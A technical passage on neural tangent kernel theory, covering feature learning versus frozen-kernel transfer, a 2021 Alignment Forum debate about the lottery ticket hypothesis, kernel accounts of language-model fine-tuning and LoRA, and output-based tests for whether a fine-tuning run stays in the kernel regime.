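The other experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In each task, the network is given one drawing of each of five characters and must then classify new drawings of the same characters. Yang and Hu pretrained with a first-order version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which uses many such tasks to find starting parameters from which the network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. A linear network with eight hidden neurons reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for the frozen-kernel limit of a linear network and 20% for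 guessing. As the width grew, accuracy approached that of the μP limit from below.

Both linear models can compute any linear function of the pixels, so the gap must come from how they learn. The linear μP limit also did better than the frozen kernel of a ReLU network, which means learning features mattered more here than having nonlinear neurons. But MAML keeps the output layer after pretraining, so the theorem about new output layers does not by itself explain the result.

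### Keeping the old output layer

A frozen kernel allows some transfer if fine-tuning keeps the output layer, because the pretrained function $g$ becomes the initial function. By the closed-form solution, learning a target function $f^*$ starting from $g$ leaves the same error as learning $f^*-g$ starting from the zero function. Without noise, this error is linear in the function being learned. It is therefore zero if the target equals $g$, and twice what it would be without pretraining if the target is $-g$, which makes the squared error four times as large.

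Now suppose that the new target has correlation $c$ with $g$, and that $g$ and the unrelated part of the target are equally hard to learn. Pretraining then multiplies the average squared error by

$$(1-c)^2+(1-c^2)=2-2c .$$

It helps only if $c$ is above ½, and for an unrelated target it doubles the error. The effect of a kernel change during pretraining does not depend on the target's sign. Adding $\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top$ to the kernel matrix, as in the earlier two-example calculation, speeds up learning of $\mathbf y$ and $-\mathbf y$ equally.

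In Omniglot, the first of the five labels stands for a different character in each task. A shared initial function therefore helps little, and most of the benefit of pretraining has to come from the features.

### The Alignment Forum debate

These results were central to a 2021 debate on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. The debate followed a post called *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. A popular version of the lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network already contains a subnetwork that is fairly good at the task, and that training strengthens it. The post replaces subnetworks with the parameter tangent space, the set of functions that the linearised model at $\theta_0$ can represent. Its author believed that this linear approximation works quite well for large networks, so that training roughly amounts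 to solving one linear equation for each example.

One commenter objected that with one example of type A and a hundred of type B, the initial gradient points almost entirely towards fitting B. The author replied that solving the equations takes many gradient steps, or a single step of Newton's method. The frozen-kernel solution supports the reply. If A and B have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and the B examples are identical, their errors decay as $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-100t}$. By $t=0.05$, the error on B has fallen by 99% and the error on A by only 5%. Both errors still go to zero, and the change in parameters stays in the space spanned by the initial gradients throughout training.

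Another commenter asked whether the tangent-space view implies that a random network already contains a dog detector. According to a reply, some combination of the output's derivatives with respect to all the parameters has to detect dogs, but no single neuron does. This requirement is much weaker, but it doesn't determine how many examples training needs to find the right combination.

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, posted on 22 April 2021, used Yang and Hu's results to argue against this picture. (GP stands for Gaussian process and refers to Bayesian inference with a random wide network as the prior.) The post's argument is that if the neurons' functions never change, any useful detector inside the network must exist at initialisation, which is extremely unlikely for something as complex as a car detector. A commenter called johnswentworth raised several objections:

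- **Neurons should change for the same reason the output does.** The author replied that the output changes by order 1 and each neuron by only $1/\sqrt n$. When johnswentworth pointed out that one step proves little, the author cited the original paper by Jacot and colleagues, where the result holds throughout training, and johnswentworth accepted this.
- **The relevant features might be combinations of neurons**, such as the principal components of the activations. The author agreed that some combinations change by order 1, but expected that almost all do not. For any fixed set of inputs, the feature kernel settles this point, because the principal components of their activations depend only on inner products that stay constant in the limit.
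- **Pretraining changes the starting point**, which affects the solution when many solutions fit the data. The author conceded this, and revised the claim to say that the NTK does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". As the author noted, flipping the sign of the new target turns the benefit into harm, which is the factor of four calculated above.
- **Kernels seemed to explain performance on ordinary tasks**, so it would be strange if transfer worked for an unrelated reason. The author answered with a study in which kernels computed from finite networks were less accurate than the trained networks, by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet, a large image collection. This moved johnswentworth moderately towards the author's view.

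Later work mostly supports the author. The kernels of image classifiers change quickly in the first epochs, and this change usually improves accuracy. The author also suspected that a fixed kernel could represent a function but need far too many examples to learn it, and the results on single-index models prove this for one class of targets.

According to the post, Yang and Hu could compute their feature-learning limit only for very shallow or linear networks. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* avoids this problem by using a different limit, based on a form of projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, deep nonlinear networks in this limit did better than finite networks trained in the normal way. Infinite width therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, although the two kinds of network were also trained with different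 algorithms.

johnswentworth also asked whether ordinary networks should stop learning features as they get larger. The author replied that developers usually increase depth along with width, so the frozen-kernel limit does not apply. μP gives a more general answer, since it preserves feature learning at any width. Haas, in a doctoral thesis on width scaling, finds that even the standard parametrisation can preserve it. With cross-entropy, training remains stable at learning rates large enough for the hidden layers to keep learning features at infinite width, although the outputs diverge.

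A study by Maddox and colleagues seemed to show successful transfer with an NTK, but the post's author found that they had first trained the network normally and then computed the kernel from the trained weights. The result is therefore not evidence that a kernel from random weights can transfer, though it suggests another use for kernels. A later commenter asked whether fine-tuning could be modelled as movement in the tangent space around the pretrained network, and the reply was yes.

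### Freezing the kernel at the pretrained weights

The frozen-kernel formula doesn't require random initial weights. Let $f_{\text{pre}}$ be the pretrained network's output function and $K_{\text{pre}}$ its kernel, computed from the gradients at the pretrained weights. If this kernel stays constant during fine-tuning with the square loss, the closed-form solution holds with $f_{\text{pre}}$ and $K_{\text{pre}}$ in place of $f_0$ and $K_0$.

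The usual proof that a wide network's kernel stays constant assumes independent random weights, so it does not cover fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights. But the ratio $\kappa=|r|\,\epsilon/G^2$ still applies, with the residual $r$, curvature $\epsilon$ and gradient length $G$ all measured at the start of fine-tuning. If the pretrained network is nearly right on the new task, $r$ is small, so $\kappa$ can be small even if the curvature is not.

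The two-parameter network $f=ab$ shows both stages. Suppose we pretrain it from $a=b=0.1$ to a target of 1, which takes it to $a=b=1$, and then fine-tune it to a new target:

| Stage | Kernel at the start | Kernel at the end | Time to cover 90% of the distance | Time predicted with a frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 3.40 | 115 |
| Fine-tuning to 1.1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
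| Fine-tuning to 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.56 | 1.15 |

A frozen kernel is useless for predicting pretraining but fairly accurate for the small adjustment to 1.1. For the large adjustment to 3, it predicts that learning happens at about half its true speed.

Yang and Hu's theorem is consistent with a frozen-kernel description of fine-tuning. The theorem concerns a kernel fixed before the network has seen any data, while $K_{\text{pre}}$ depends on the pretraining data through the learned weights. The kernel changes during pretraining, so predicting pretraining requires state beyond the outputs. At the start of fine-tuning, the only part of that state that matters is the kernel, which one can measure. If the kernel hardly changes during fine-tuning, it can be treated as a known constant, and the outputs are again a closed description.

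One has to measure the kernel, because the pretrained network's outputs do not determine it. For 24 training examples and two outputs, the kernel matrix on the training data has $48\times48=2{,}304$ entries, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

### Kernel accounts of language-model fine-tuning

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on 14 language tasks. It built on work by Wei and colleagues, who had found that kernel regression with $K_{\text{pre}}$ came within 6 percentage points of full fine-tuning on several image tasks. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues wanted partly to explain why fine-tuning 100 million or more parameters on a couple of dozen examples does not cause severe overfitting. The linearised model suggests an answer, because with 24 examples and two outputs its parameters can move in at most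 48 independent directions.

Malladi and colleagues say that training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

- **Linearisation:** each step changes the output by approximately the gradient times the change in the parameters.
- **Fixed features:** the gradient of the output stays approximately what it was before fine-tuning.

Sufficiently small steps always meet the first condition, so whether both hold depends mainly on the second. The second is also stricter than requiring a constant kernel, since rotating all the gradients together would change the features without changing their inner products. The stricter condition is useful for Adam, whose updates depend on the individual gradient entries.

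They compared two ways of turning a pretrained masked language model, which predicts missing words, into a classifier. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the original and rewrites the task as a missing-word problem. To classify a film review, for example, one appends "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

The kernel performed well only with prompts, and the prompt had to be meaningful. Where it performed well, kernel dynamics could often describe the course of fine-tuning too. Accuracy alone would not show this, because a fixed kernel could match the accuracy of fine-tuning even if the network's own kernel had changed.

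They explain the role of prompts through the size of the initial error. They call a task natural if the loss derivative on every example tends to zero as the pretrained model gets wider, so an infinitely wide model would already solve the prompted task perfectly. They prove that fine-tuning on such tasks can show kernel behaviour in wide networks, including transformers. This matches the estimate from $\kappa$, where a small residual keeps training lazy. A model with a randomly initialised output layer cannot meet the condition because its initial error stays large at any width.

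A large error from random output weights plausibly contributes to the kernel's poor results, but it cannot be the whole reason. In the standard fine-tuning runs, Malladi and colleagues first trained the new output layer with the rest of the network frozen, and the kernel still did poorly.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, for which the ordinary NTK is the wrong kernel. Malladi and colleagues argue that early in fine-tuning, with a small learning rate, the gradients Adam averages are nearly constant, so its update reduces to sign descent. In their experiments, sign descent performed about as well as Adam. They therefore used the single-example kernel for sign descent described earlier. This kernel is not symmetric, which makes kernel regression harder, so they also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients.

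The experiments cover masked language models and classification tasks with little data. Long fine-tuning runs on large datasets, or reinforcement learning that substantially changes a model's behaviour, can require much larger changes in the outputs. The small-residual argument then no longer applies.

### Low-rank adapters

Malladi and colleagues also use the kernel to explain why fine-tuning still works when weight changes are restricted to a small subspace. The best-known such method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains a product $BA$ that is added to it. $A$ has only $r$ rows and starts random, while $B$ has $r$ columns and starts at zero.

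Suppose that $h$ is the activation vector entering $W$ for one input and $\delta$ is the sensitivity of the output to the vector leaving it. With full fine-tuning, this matrix contributes $(\delta\cdot\delta')(h\cdot h')$ to the kernel. With LoRA, only $B$ contributes at the start, and its part is

$$(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(Ah\cdot Ah').$$

If the entries of $A$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/r$, the average of $Ah\cdot Ah'$ is $h\cdot h'$. The squared length of $Ah$ typically differs from that of $h$ by about 50% for $r=8$ and about 12% for $r=128$. These deviations partly cancel across the many weight matrices of a large model, so LoRA can start with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and learn in nearly the same way, with far fewer trainable parameters.

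The adapter can leave the kernel regime even when the pretrained model does not. Even if the output were exactly linear in $W$, it would not be linear in $A$ and $B$ together. As $B$ grows, the kernel gains a new term, $(h\cdot h')(B^\top\delta\cdot B^\top\delta')$, and changes in $A$ alter the original term. For one adapted matrix, this is the two-layer linear network from earlier, so $BA$, $BB^\top$ and $A^\top A$ form a closed description under gradient flow. Training only $B$ would keep the kernel constant in this case.

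### How to tell that a fine-tuning run has left the kernel regime

The most direct test of whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime is to predict the model's outputs from the measured $K_{\text{pre}}$ and compare them with the real outputs on new inputs throughout the run. The prediction comes from solving the output equation with the same loss, learning rate and order of examples. For large models, it is easier to fine-tune the linearised model from the same weights with the same settings, which gives the same prediction for gradient descent without storing the kernel. A clear gap between the predicted and real outputs shows that the run has left the kernel regime, even if the final accuracies are equal.

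Measuring the kernel before and after fine-tuning helps find the cause of a gap. The kernel should be computed from the gradients of the logits, not the probabilities, and for LoRA these gradients should be taken with respect to the adapter weights. The comparison should include the kernel's overall size as well as the angle between the two kernel matrices. Measuring only how far the weights moved is not enough, because the effect of that distance depends on the curvature.

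For the square loss and plain gradient descent, we can also test for the kernel regime using only the outputs. In this regime, the change in every output is linear in the initial residuals. Suppose we fine-tune one copy of the model on the targets $\mathbf y$ and another on the reflected targets $2\mathbf f_{\text{pre}}-\mathbf y$, which reverses every initial residual. The changes in the two copies' outputs should then be equal and opposite at every step.

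In the two-parameter network, pretrained to an output of 1, the changes at time 0.5 are:

| Pair of targets | Changes with a frozen kernel | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.9 | +0.063 and −0.063 | +0.065 and −0.062 |
| 3 and −1 | +1.26 and −1.26 | +1.73 and −0.77 |

The second pair clearly fails the test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the test misses corrections that also change sign with the residuals. Repeating the run with all the initial residuals doubled can detect those too, since every change in the outputs should exactly double in the kernel regime.
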